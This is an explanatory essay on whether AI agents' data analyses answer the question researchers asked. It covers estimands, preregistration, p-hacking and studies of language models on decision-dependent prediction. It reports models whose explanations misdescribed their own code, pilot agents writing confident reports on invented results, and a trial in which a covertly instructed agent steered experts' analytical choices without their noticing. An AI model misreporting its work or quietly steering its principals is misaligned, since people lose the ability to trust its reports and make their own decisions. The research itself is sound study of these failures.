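# Whether AI-run data analyses answer the question the researcher asked

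## From a research question to a reported result

Much research in medicine, education and the social sciences starts with a question about people and a dataset that may answer it. A researcher turns the question into a calculation, runs it on the data and explains what the result means. Until recently, researchers did all of this themselves, using software for the arithmetic. They can now give the whole job to an AI agent. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes and runs code and uses the output to choose its next step. The researcher supplies a question and a data file and gets back a finished report.

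Such a report can be competent throughout and still answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. The stated question is what the researcher asked, in their own words, before anyone had seen a result. Faithfulness is the degree to which an analysis estimates, tests and reports what the stated question and the accompanying plan call for. A departure is any point where the analysis differs from that question or plan, whether or not the report discloses it.

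### The steps of an analysis

In an invented example, a researcher asks whether offering a tutoring programme raised maths scores among all pupils offered it. The data cover six years and 12,000 pupils. Each year the schools drew lots to decide which pupils would get the offer, and some who got it never turned up. The researcher writes a short plan with a single statistical test and gives the question, data and plan to an agent.

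The question in words has to become an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. An estimand specifies the outcome, the comparison and the population. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". If it is defined only as "the tutoring coefficient in my regression", changing the regression changes the question, possibly without anyone noticing.

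Medicine has gone a long way towards making this routine. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains an international guideline for clinical trials under which an estimand has five parts. Four are fairly obvious, and in the tutoring case they are the population (the pupils), the conditions compared (offer against no offer), the outcome (the maths score) and the summary measure (the difference in average score). The fifth deals with "intercurrent events", which happen after a study begins and change what an outcome means, such as a patient giving up the drug. A pupil staying at home after getting the offer is one such event. The researcher asked about all pupils offered the programme, so the question already includes those who stay at home.

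Other researchers leave some participants out of the analysis, with good reason. Kahan and colleagues describe FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of managing fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which hospitals may cancel a patient's operation after the patient has joined. The choice of method cannot affect someone who never has the operation, so including such patients pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The trial's estimand therefore covers only patients who would have surgery under either method. Excluding people is right in that trial but wrong in the tutoring study only because the researchers wanted to know different things.

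"Estimand" is easy to confuse with "estimator", the statistical method that produces a number, and "estimate", the number it produces.

An analysis plan sets out in writing, before anyone sees results, the estimand, the data, the model and the decision rule, which specifies what results will count as support for the hypothesis. The tutoring plan might count the programme as having worked if pupils offered tutoring score higher on average and the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the programme had no effect, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A study with several outcomes needs a more elaborate rule. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, give the example of counting a hypothesis as supported if four of six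 estimates are negative and significant.

Then someone has to decide how to handle missing scores, duplicate entries and odd codes. The published text often omits these decisions. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT 5.5, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 article on immigration and attitudes to social policy. The article and its supplement left four choices about the sample unstated. One concerned an income variable in which the value 999,996 stood for "no answer". When the agents had to guess these choices, their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. Once they had the original code, both agents matched the published coefficients exactly.

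A specification is one complete set of choices about sample, variables and model, and it yields one estimate. An agent has the most freedom when making these choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) a hypothesis, a dataset and a fixed estimand. The agents chose how to clean the data, how to treat missing values, which covariates (other factors to adjust for) to include and which estimator to use. Each had a live Python session and up to 60 minutes or 250 messages to run code, read the output and try again. An agent working this way has seen a result before it picks its second specification. The agents in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues had no fixed estimand and also wrote the research design.

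The agent must then turn the estimate into a verdict, which is its stated conclusion about the hypothesis. For example, "Pupils with an offer scored 1.2 points higher" is an estimate, and "The programme raised maths scores" is a verdict. The decision rule is supposed to link the two. The agent then writes the report, which is all that most readers will see. The execution log is the full record of the agent's prompts, code, outputs and intermediate steps.

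Some set-ups add a final check, such as an AI auditor or a gate. An AI auditor is a language model that reads another agent's analysis and judges whether it is valid. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the whole log, because in pilot runs some agents had written confident reports on invented results and others had recalled the published findings of a well-known study without analysing the data. A gate is a cruder, fixed check, run by ordinary code, that a result must pass before it can be reported as supported. A gate for the tutoring study could count the pupils in the analysis and reject the result if there were fewer than 12,000.

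### What the tutoring agent returns

The tutoring case has no gate, and the agent reports a favorable result. It estimates the effect among pupils who attended, using data on 5,400 pupils from three of the six years. The agent ran eight models and presents one of them, with p = 0.03.

| | Stated question and plan | The agent's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of the offer on all pupils offered tutoring | Effect among pupils who attended |
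| Data | Six years, 12,000 pupils | Three years, 5,400 pupils |
| Analyses run | One test | Eight models |
| Result presented | The planned test, whatever its outcome | One model of the eight, with p = 0.03 |

Every row contains a departure, and each could have a reasonable justification. Tutoring can hardly help a pupil who doesn't attend. The exam might have changed after the third year. Running extra models is ordinary good practice if the report shows them all. But pupils who attend regularly are probably more motivated than those who don't, so comparing them with pupils who were never offered tutoring loses the benefit of assigning the offers by lot. A school deciding whether to pay for the programme again also needs to know the effect of offering it, counting the pupils who didn't attend. How much weight to give each departure is a separate measurement problem.

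Fitting eight models undermines the p-value most. A p-value of 0.03 can be taken at face value only if the agent ran one test. If a programme has no effect and the agent runs eight independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent. Models fitted to overlapping groups of pupils are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, though still well above 3 per cent if the models differ much. Trying specifications until one gives a wanted result, then reporting it as if it were the only one tried, is p-hacking. Whether the tutoring agent did this depends on how it chose the model it presented, which a reader could learn from the execution log but not from the report.

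### Faithful, correct, reproducible

An analysis is correct if its method gives a valid answer to the question it addresses. The tutoring agent could have made every appropriate statistical adjustment to the attenders' data and still have correctly answered a question the researcher didn't ask. An agent can also follow the researcher's plan and get an incorrect result. If the plan said to enter missing scores as zero, an agent that did so would be faithful to the plan, but its estimate would be invalid.

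*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes this argument about research plans in general. Strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty plan, while a deviation may make the statistics valid again, or invalidate them if it brings in further choices that depend on the data. Departures should therefore be disclosed and explained, but they are only sometimes faults. An agent that noticed the instruction about zeros, refused to follow it and said so would have departed from its plan and helped its researcher.

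A result is reproducible if someone else who runs the same code on the same data gets the same numbers. Reproducibility is by far the easiest of these properties to check, but it is almost no evidence of faithfulness, since the one model the tutoring agent chose to present will give p = 0.03 on every run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in research that uses language models to label data. A sceptical reader reruns the reported prompt on the reported model and is reassured by similar output, although the researcher may have picked that prompt because of its output.

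### Human analysts with the same data

Experiments with human researchers strongly suggest that we can't catch unfaithful analyses by giving many analysts the same question and distrusting those who disagree.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams used the same data on 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Their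 expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's methods did not readily explain the spread in estimates.

The range slightly overstates the disagreement. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, had very wide margins of error, and the other 27 lie between 0.89 and 1.71. The split of twenty to nine is also a poor guide to which teams' estimates differed. A team with an odds ratio of 1.03 counted as finding an effect because its margin of error was tiny, while a team with an odds ratio of 1.18 did not.

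Part of the spread arises because the wording of the question permits every set of adjustments the teams chose. Read literally, the question calls for a comparison of two rates, with no adjustment. Read as a question about bias, it is about whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, and then a player's position matters, since defenders may foul more than wingers. All the teams accounted for the number of games played. Beyond that, three adjusted for nothing, three adjusted only for position, and others adjusted for as many as seven variables.

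Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger experiment and tracked the analysts more closely. They gave 73 teams international survey data and the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies, and had each team submit its plan before running its models. The resulting 1,253 models produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. A little over half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9 per cent were significantly positive. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of 89 verdicts (some teams gave one for each of two measures of immigration), supported it in 23, and said in 12 that these data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the teams' decisions and characteristics in detail and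 still could not explain 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The share of a team's tests that favoured its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name. They had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing, and could compare countries with each other or with their own past. With so many options, Engzell wrote, "it would be remarkable if results did not vary", and most of the estimates were close to zero anyway. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers need careful hypotheses, but said they had aimed to copy a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both sides accept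 that the sentence the teams received left a lot open, and Engzell allows that much published work is no better specified.

These two topics may have been unusually sensitive to the choice of analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies from across the field and had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. The estimates agreed less well than the conclusions, with only 34 per cent falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The analysts could see the published study, which may have drawn them towards its methods, so analysts given only the question could well differ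 more.

A question stated in words seldom determines a single analysis. Two analysts can choose different estimands, years or covariates and both be faithful to the question, so variation alone does not prove that either was unfaithful. (Bertran and colleagues found that AI agents' analyses vary in much the same way.) Agreement does not prove faithfulness either, since twenty agents with the same tendencies could all drop the same three years of pupils. Breznau and colleagues found some real departures by comparing each team's code with the model that team had meant to run. Some of the code did not contain the intended model, and several results and conclusions changed once the teams knew.

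### Why researchers preregister

That comparison needs a record of what the researcher intended, preferably one that nobody can change unnoticed. Researchers can create such a record through preregistration, which means depositing a dated analysis plan. The practice began in medicine, with public registers of clinical trials. Psychologists and other social scientists adopted it, and extended it to the details of the analysis, as evidence grew that many published findings would not replicate.

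P-hacking was one of the suspected causes, and Thomas and colleagues describe a well-known case. Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University published a series of appealing results, including that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators later found that the lab had repeatedly split and reanalysed its data until something significant appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of the lab's papers, and Wansink resigned. Most of the danger is less dramatic, and *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* attributes it to ordinary confirmation, hindsight and outcome bias, which lead researchers who have seen the results to find the choices that produced the pleasing ones more sensible than they would have seemed beforehand.

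According to the same article, a researcher who preregisters commits to specifying the design and analysis beforehand, posting the plan in a public repository before observing the outcomes, and reporting all of the planned analyses. The last commitment is easy to overlook, but it matters most in the tutoring case, where the planned test is missing from the report. The form can be short. AsPredicted, a popular registration site, asks about the hypothesis, the outcome, the conditions compared, the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size and a few other things. The tutoring researcher could fill it in within minutes: offer against no offer, maths score, one test, no exclusions, 12,000 pupils. Anyone who compared the form with the agent's report would see the discrepancy at once. A more demanding option is the registered report, described in *Lessons learned*, an account of one brain-imaging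 centre's move to open science. A journal reviews the plan before the research starts and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the results whatever they are.

Sources differ on how much preregistration is worth when the data already exist, as they do for the tutoring programme. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* says it can still be useful. Thomas and colleagues say that the protection "depends critically" on the data not existing when the researcher commits to the plan. The second view seems stronger when agents do the analysis. Looking through six years of scores before writing the plan used to take a person some days, but an agent can run eight models in an hour, and the date on the deposited plan shows only that the plan came before the report. Even so, the plan would commit the researcher to a population, a span of years and a number of tests, and the tutoring agent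 departed from all three.

Depositing a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 openly preregistered papers in the journal *Psychological Science*, which found that researchers had often deviated from their plans. The checkers could identify these deviations because the plans were public.

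## Estimating a different quantity from the one asked about

The tutoring agent changed the estimand when it estimated the effect of attending tutoring instead of the effect of being offered it. The output would look much the same either way, since both effects are measured in points on a maths test and people loosely call both "the effect of tutoring".

A researcher turns a question first into a theoretical estimand and then into an empirical estimand, terms that *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) takes from Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart. The theoretical estimand is the quantity the researcher would like to know, whether or not any dataset could contain it. For the tutoring programme, it is the average score if every pupil had an offer minus the average score if none did. This difference can't be observed directly, because no pupil both has an offer and doesn't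 have one. The empirical estimand is a quantity that can be calculated from data, here the difference in average score between pupils with an offer and pupils without one. The two estimands are equal because the schools chose by lottery which pupils got offers.

Most data don't come from a lottery, so the second step rests on assumptions that someone has to state and defend. Analysts can easily skip that work, compute whatever the data most readily yield, and report it as the quantity they were asked for. People did this long before language models. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Its cost predictions looked sound for both Black and White patients, but at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

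### Risk with services and risk without them

Zhang and Coston tested language models on a related substitution, which they call decision dependency and which can arise whenever past decisions have altered the outcomes in a dataset. Their main setting is a child-welfare hotline, where a worker screens each case in or out. Screening a case in opens an investigation and leads to services such as counselling and home visits. To decide, the worker needs to know how likely the child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. But the agency's records show what happened after earlier calls, many of which led to services.

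Suppose 100 children look alike in the records. The agency gave services to 80 of them, and 8 of the 80 (10 per cent) came to harm. It gave none to the other 20, and 8 of the 20 (40 per cent) came to harm. In total, 16 of the 100 children came to harm, so a model trained on all the records predicts a 16 per cent risk for the next such child. The risk without services is 40 per cent. A worker who takes 16 per cent to be the risk without services may well screen the child out, although the figure is that low only because the agency gave services to most of the earlier children.

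The mistake can also rank children in the wrong order. In a second invented group of 100, 1 of the 10 children the agency served came to harm, as did 18 of the 90 it did not serve. The group's recorded risk is 19 per cent, and its risk without services is 20 per cent. The model would rank this group as higher risk than the first, even though the first group's risk without services is twice as high.

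In symbols, X stands for a child's recorded features, T is 1 if the child received the intervention and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without the intervention. The worker needs

E[Y(0) | X],

the expected outcome without intervention for a child with features X. A model trained on every record estimates

E[Y | X],

the expected recorded outcome for such a child under whatever mixture of decisions the agency happened to make. For a child who got no services, Y(0) is simply Y. For a child who did, nobody ever observes Y(0), so getting from the records to the target takes assumptions:

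- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the child actually received.
- **No interference:** one child's outcome does not depend on decisions about other children.
- **Conditional ignorability:** among children with the same recorded features, who received services had nothing to do with how they would have fared without them.
- **Overlap:** some children of every relevant kind went without services, so that Pr(T = 0 | X) is above zero.

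The target then follows in two moves:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Ignorability gives the first equality, because it makes the untreated children representative of all children with the same features. Consistency gives the second. The expression on the right is the average recorded outcome among untreated children, which is 40 per cent in the first example. A model can learn this average from the untreated records alone, so the fix can be as small as one line of code that drops the treated cases before training.

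Zhang and Coston accepted two other repairs. An analyst can train the model on all cases with T as a predictor, and set T to 0 when predicting. Or the analyst can give treated cases a weight of zero and each untreated case a weight of 1 / Pr(T = 0 | X). In the example the untreated share is 0.2, so each of the 20 untreated children counts five times, and the 8 who came to harm represent 40 in 100. Zhang and Coston did not accept a common weighting scheme meant for estimating average treatment effects, because it leaves the treated children's outcomes in the training data.

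The gap between the recorded risk and the target depends on how many people received the intervention and how well it worked. Under the same assumptions, the recorded risk differs from the target by Pr(T = 1 | X) times the effect of the intervention, which in the example is 0.8 × (10 − 40), or minus 24 percentage points. The gap was smaller in records from Allegheny County that Coston and others had analysed earlier, where workers screened in about half the calls and 25 per cent of children had another report within six months. From the same data, that figure was estimated at 30 per cent if workers had screened everyone out and 20 per cent if they had screened everyone in.

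Ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail. Hotline workers hear things that are not in the records, such as how frightened the caller sounds. If they gave services to the children who seemed in most danger, those 80 children would have fared worse without help than the other 20, and even 40 per cent is too low. Whether this happened cannot be checked from the records alone. Any report of an analysis that trains on untreated cases should at least state that the results depend on ignorability.

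### What eleven models estimated

Zhang and Coston gave each model a short description of a dataset, a data dictionary and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code. The basic child-welfare request was to "Build a predictive model for re_referred", the column recording whether another report followed within six months, to identify children at high risk and "inform future screening decisions". According to the dictionary, screened-in cases received an investigation and a referral for family services. These materials contained the facts needed to spot the problem, but the request did not specify which quantity to estimate.

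Two more settings had the same structure. In healthcare, the decision was whether to enrol a patient in a care-management programme, and the target was the patient's expected cost without enrolment. In employment, the decision was whether to enrol a jobseeker in training, and the target was the jobseeker's expected earnings without it. Six further versions of each request added guidance, ranging from a plain description of how the predictions would be used in the decision to a full specification of the target, assumption and procedure.

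The researchers tested six older models in August 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and five newer ones in late September (Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol). Each model answered each version 30 times per dataset, giving 9,240 responses in total. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code estimated the outcome without intervention.

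| Guidance in the request | Older: child welfare | Older: employment | Older: healthcare | Newer: child welfare | Newer: employment | Newer: healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 78 | 2 |
| Plain description of the decision and its possible effects | 51 | 51 | 57 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with the target mentioned | 56 | 79 | 67 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| The same, with the target defined | 68 | 78 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
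| Formal target and ignorability assumption | 93 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses. One of the researchers scored a sample by hand and agreed with Claude about the target in 104 of 105 responses from newer models, so the scoring is probably not a serious source of error.

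A larger reservation is that the models were not working as agents. Each wrote its code in a single reply, and nobody ran it. An agent could have run the code and tried again, but this alone probably would not have helped. Analysts usually check how well a model predicts outcomes in records held back from training, and those records contain the same mixture of past decisions. A model of the recorded outcome can easily pass that check while giving the wrong risk for every child who might need services.

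Several of the averages combine models with very different success rates. Of the 34 newer-model responses that found the child-welfare target without guidance, Opus 5.5 wrote 24, Fable 5.1 wrote 7 and GPT-6 Sol wrote 3. GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 never found it. With a plain description, the older models succeeded in 51 per cent of child-welfare attempts, but three of them together succeeded in 89 of 90 attempts and the other three in 2 of 90. A researcher using a single model should therefore expect it to succeed almost always or almost never.

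The models did better on the employment data, although the problem was formally the same. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had been trained on the dataset, which comes from a job-training experiment that causal inference researchers have studied for decades, paying close attention to this issue. Zhang and Coston had renamed the columns and slightly altered the numbers to hide the data's origin. But the newer models named a source or related study in 26 per cent of healthcare responses and under 2 per cent of employment ones, so they showed more signs of recognising the data on which they did worst. This may still be compatible with the suspected explanation, because the healthcare data come from the study of an algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, and a model that recalled that study would have been checking for a different error. If familiarity did help with employment,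 the child-welfare figures better indicate how models would perform on a researcher's own unpublished data.

Most of the unguided responses modeled the column re_referred, as requested, but that does not make them faithful, because the request also gave the model's purpose, which is part of the question. A risk score that is low because past workers intervened is a poor basis for deciding whether to intervene. When the request defined high risk as a high risk of re-referral if the case is screened out, the older models still failed to estimate that risk in 57 of 180 child-welfare responses. Those responses were unfaithful even if the purpose is not counted as part of the question.

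The newer models succeeded in 448 of 450 responses when given a plain description, which is impressive but slightly overstates their ability, because whoever wrote the description had already noticed the problem. It mentioned that screening "may have protective effects" and said that the finished model should not need to know the screening decision. The result therefore shows that these models reliably act on decision dependency when a researcher raises it. The row without guidance shows how often they do so when the researcher has not thought of it.

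When the request told the models to train only on untreated cases, nearly all of them did. But only 13 of 534 such responses from the older models, and 95 of 450 from the newer ones, stated any assumption that the procedure needs. A researcher who gives this instruction also has to supply the reasons for trusting the procedure.

In 43 child-welfare responses, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to score individual children, citing concerns about ranking families, and instead offered code for overall re-referral rates by screening decision. They also changed the quantity being estimated, but openly and for a reason the researcher might respect. Zhang and Coston left these responses out of their percentages.

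### Changes of target that the response discloses

Many of the newer models' responses described the problem in prose but did not fix it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of healthcare responses and 14 per cent of employment responses. Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare responses, 28 explained the problem and none fixed it.

Some of these responses stated the consequence openly. One employment response trained a model on everyone's earnings, then stated, "This model predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment," and added that the model did not estimate earnings without training. All 21 employment responses in this group included such a warning, as did 63 of the 86 in child welfare, but only 25 of the 60 in healthcare. The rest discussed the effect of past decisions without clearly stating that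 it affected their own predictions, so a hurried reader could assume the code had accounted for it.

Even if the AI discloses that it estimated a different quantity, the analysis is still a departure, because the researcher does not have the quantity the question called for. There is a case for leniency, since the researcher has learned something the request overlooked and can ask for a one-line fix. A disclosed change is also much better than an undisclosed one, and a researcher who did want the recorded outcome has lost nothing.

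The warning, however, appears in the explanation, while the code produces the scores. A colleague who runs the code six months later, or a hotline worker who sees "16%" on a screen, gets the number without the warning. The models that wrote the warnings could also have fixed the problem, since GPT-6 Astra estimated the child-welfare target quantity in all 30 of its responses to the plain description. It could have written both versions and let the researcher choose. It therefore makes sense to record separately whether a response departs from the question and whether it discloses the departure, so that it can get credit for disclosure without being counted as faithful to the question.

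Other responses claimed to estimate the intended outcome but did not. In one example from Zhang and Coston, the code trained on screened-in and screened-out cases together, but the response claimed that users could rank cases by their risk "if a case were not screened in". They classed a response as misleading if it claimed to estimate the intended outcome while its code did something else or its explanation misdescribed the code. Among the older models, the share of misleading responses rose from 3.8 per cent without guidance to 8.1 per cent with the plain-language descriptions. A likely reason is that the descriptions supplied the right words, which a model could repeat in its explanation without changing its procedure. Among the newer models, the share was about 1 per cent without guidance and almost zero with it.

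Asking the model afterwards helps somewhat to identify analyses that missed the target. In a follow-up with the six older models, Zhang and Coston asked which children's outcomes the code had used and how confident the model was that this choice avoided the distortion caused by services. The models could also answer that their approach did not try to avoid the distortion. When asked for a percentage, they gave that answer for 306 of the 410 responses that had missed the target, but also for 104 of the 830 that had hit it. Their answers also depended on the format of the question. For 331 of 1,260 responses, a model said that its approach did not try to avoid the distortion when asked for a percentage, but chose a level of confidence when offered a list of categories.

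### Who chooses when an analyst works with the agent

In these tests, no analyst was involved between the request and the code. Analysts who work alongside an agent could in principle catch a change of estimand as it happens, and according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that these experts still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised experiment, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with causes and effects, spent about an hour analysing a dataset with an AI agent and writing a recommendation. Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

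The dataset described an invented farming co-operative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40 per cent of members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend or end the service. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but the board never defined productivity. The analysts had to define it themselves and fill several other gaps. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the five decisions and the two options for each.

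| Decision | One option | The other option | What the decision settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Estimand |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All member farms | Estimand |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production | Estimand |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Difference-in-differences | Estimator |
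| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it | Verdict |

The first method compares enrolled farms with the others and adjusts for recorded differences between them. Difference-in-differences estimates how much more the enrolled farms improved over time than the others. Both can be reasonable, but they rest on different assumptions.

Such choices can decide the answer, as two invented examples show. If the advice raised both yield and operating costs per hectare by 5 per cent, the service would pass on the first measure of productivity and show no effect on the second. If enrolled farms gained 6 per cent and the other farms would gain 1 per cent, the effect on enrolled farms would be well above the board's threshold, but the effect across all members would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1, or 3 per cent, at the threshold's lower edge. The board's question does not settle which farms to count, since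 ending the service would affect the enrolled farms and extending it would affect the rest.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (roughly 86 against 14 per cent). Agreement was higher still, at 92 per cent according to Zhang and Coston, on the outcome measure, the choice that does most to define the estimand.

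Analysts often agreed with the agent because they had no opinion and accepted a sensible suggestion. Cornelißen reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions the agent made its suggestion before the analyst had taken a side, and that in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also moved analysts who had already made up their minds. When it disagreed with them, 60 per cent switched, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement made switching 53 points more likely than agreement did. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

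When participants were asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most still recalled their decisions accurately. A colleague reading these justifications would find sensible reasons for each choice but little sign that they came from the agent.

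None of this makes the analyses unfaithful to the board's question, since both options were defensible at every step, and following honest advice on a close call is not obviously a mistake. The objection is that the choice of estimand depends on what someone wants to know. A board that cares about its members' profits has a reason to prefer yield per unit of cost, and neither the agent nor the analyst could learn that preference from the data. An analyst unsure what the board meant by productivity should probably have asked, but in the trial a coin flip mostly settled the choice. Turner similarly argues that an analyst signing off such work should be able to explain why each choice fits the research question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives.

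The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's lean at that step raised the chance of a matching recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on the planned test (p = 0.069). A trial of 50 people can easily miss an effect of that size. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation earlier. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the randomly assigned leans alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the threshold, but an exploratory result needs repeating before it can be treated as strong evidence.

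The trial has other limits, several of which Cornelißen sets out. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard against flexible analysis, although a 72-point effect is hard to explain that way. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People may well defer less in a field where they know what the terms should mean.

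Unlike an ordinary agent, this one was instructed to take a side. It argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. But in a check with no assigned side, it still picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The coin flips at least spread the participants across both options. If analysts all defer to an agent this consistent, most will define productivity the same way, and their agreement will prove little.

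Other evidence suggests that using the agent improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, the comparison was not randomised. According to 新智元, the researchers recruited 61 people, and 11 chose to work without the agent. The 55 per cent is therefore about six analyses, by people who may have differed from the others in skill or in how they liked to work.

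Even so, the gap is large, and an agent that writes competent code plausibly prevents many mistakes. An analyst can benefit from this and still end up with the estimand the agent steered them toward. A reviewer looking for errors will find faulty code but, as Cornelißen points out, will miss a choice that the agent steered, because the choice is not an error.

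## Leaving out data that were available

The tutoring agent analysed 5,400 of the 12,000 pupils. It excluded some by changing the estimand to the effect among attenders, since pupils who never attended can't contribute to that effect. It excluded others by dropping three of the six years, which it could have done while still estimating the quantity the researcher asked about.

Suppose a researcher asks how a tutoring programme affected all the pupils who were offered it. The programme ran for six years with equal numbers of pupils each year, and the offer of tutoring changed the average score by 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1 points in successive years. The average effect is 1 point over all six years and 2.3 points over the first three. Both figures are correct for the years they cover, but only the six-year average answers the researcher's question. Six years of data contain 21 unbroken runs of one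 or more years, so an analyst free to choose among them can usually find one that makes the programme look better. An analysis can leave out sites, age groups or countries in the same way.

An analysis can also keep every record but leave out a variable that is relevant to the question. Suppose that 10 per cent of physically active people and 20 per cent of inactive people in a survey are depressed, whatever their vitamin D level. If 80 per cent of people with high vitamin D are active, but only 40 per cent of those with low vitamin D are, then 12 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second will be depressed. An analysis that ignores activity will find this four-point difference. The association is real, but it comes entirely from activity, so it gives the wrong answer to a researcher who asked whether vitamin D protects against depression.

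The agent may also ignore evidence that it produced itself. The tutoring agent might tabulate the effect by year, find that it disappears after the third year, and then write a report that ignores the table. In such cases the agent can analyze all the data and still leave out a result when it draws its conclusion.

### When leaving data out is legitimate

Some exclusions follow from the question, as when the surgical trial FLO-ELA left out patients who never had the operation. Others remove records that are plainly invalid, such as duplicates. Ignoring a variable can also be right. If tutoring works partly by making pupils more confident, adjusting for confidence measured after the programme would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. An agent should also discard a result if it finds a bug in the code that produced it. In each of these cases, the reason for leaving something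 out would hold whichever way the results came out.

Excluding data for a plausible reason can still favour one answer. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) tested whether AI agents process more text, and so cost more, when they review lower-quality code. It covered 465 proposed code changes and three language models, or 1,395 runs. The researchers fixed their exclusion rules in advance (one covered code repositories that were no longer available) and reported that the rules removed 28 runs. In a pilot, dropping review sessions that stopped before finishing strengthened the relationship for one model in the direction the researchers had predicted, from a slope of −0.089 to −0.110. They therefore kept unfinished sessions in the main analysis and repeated it without them as a check.

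### 341 papers from one health survey

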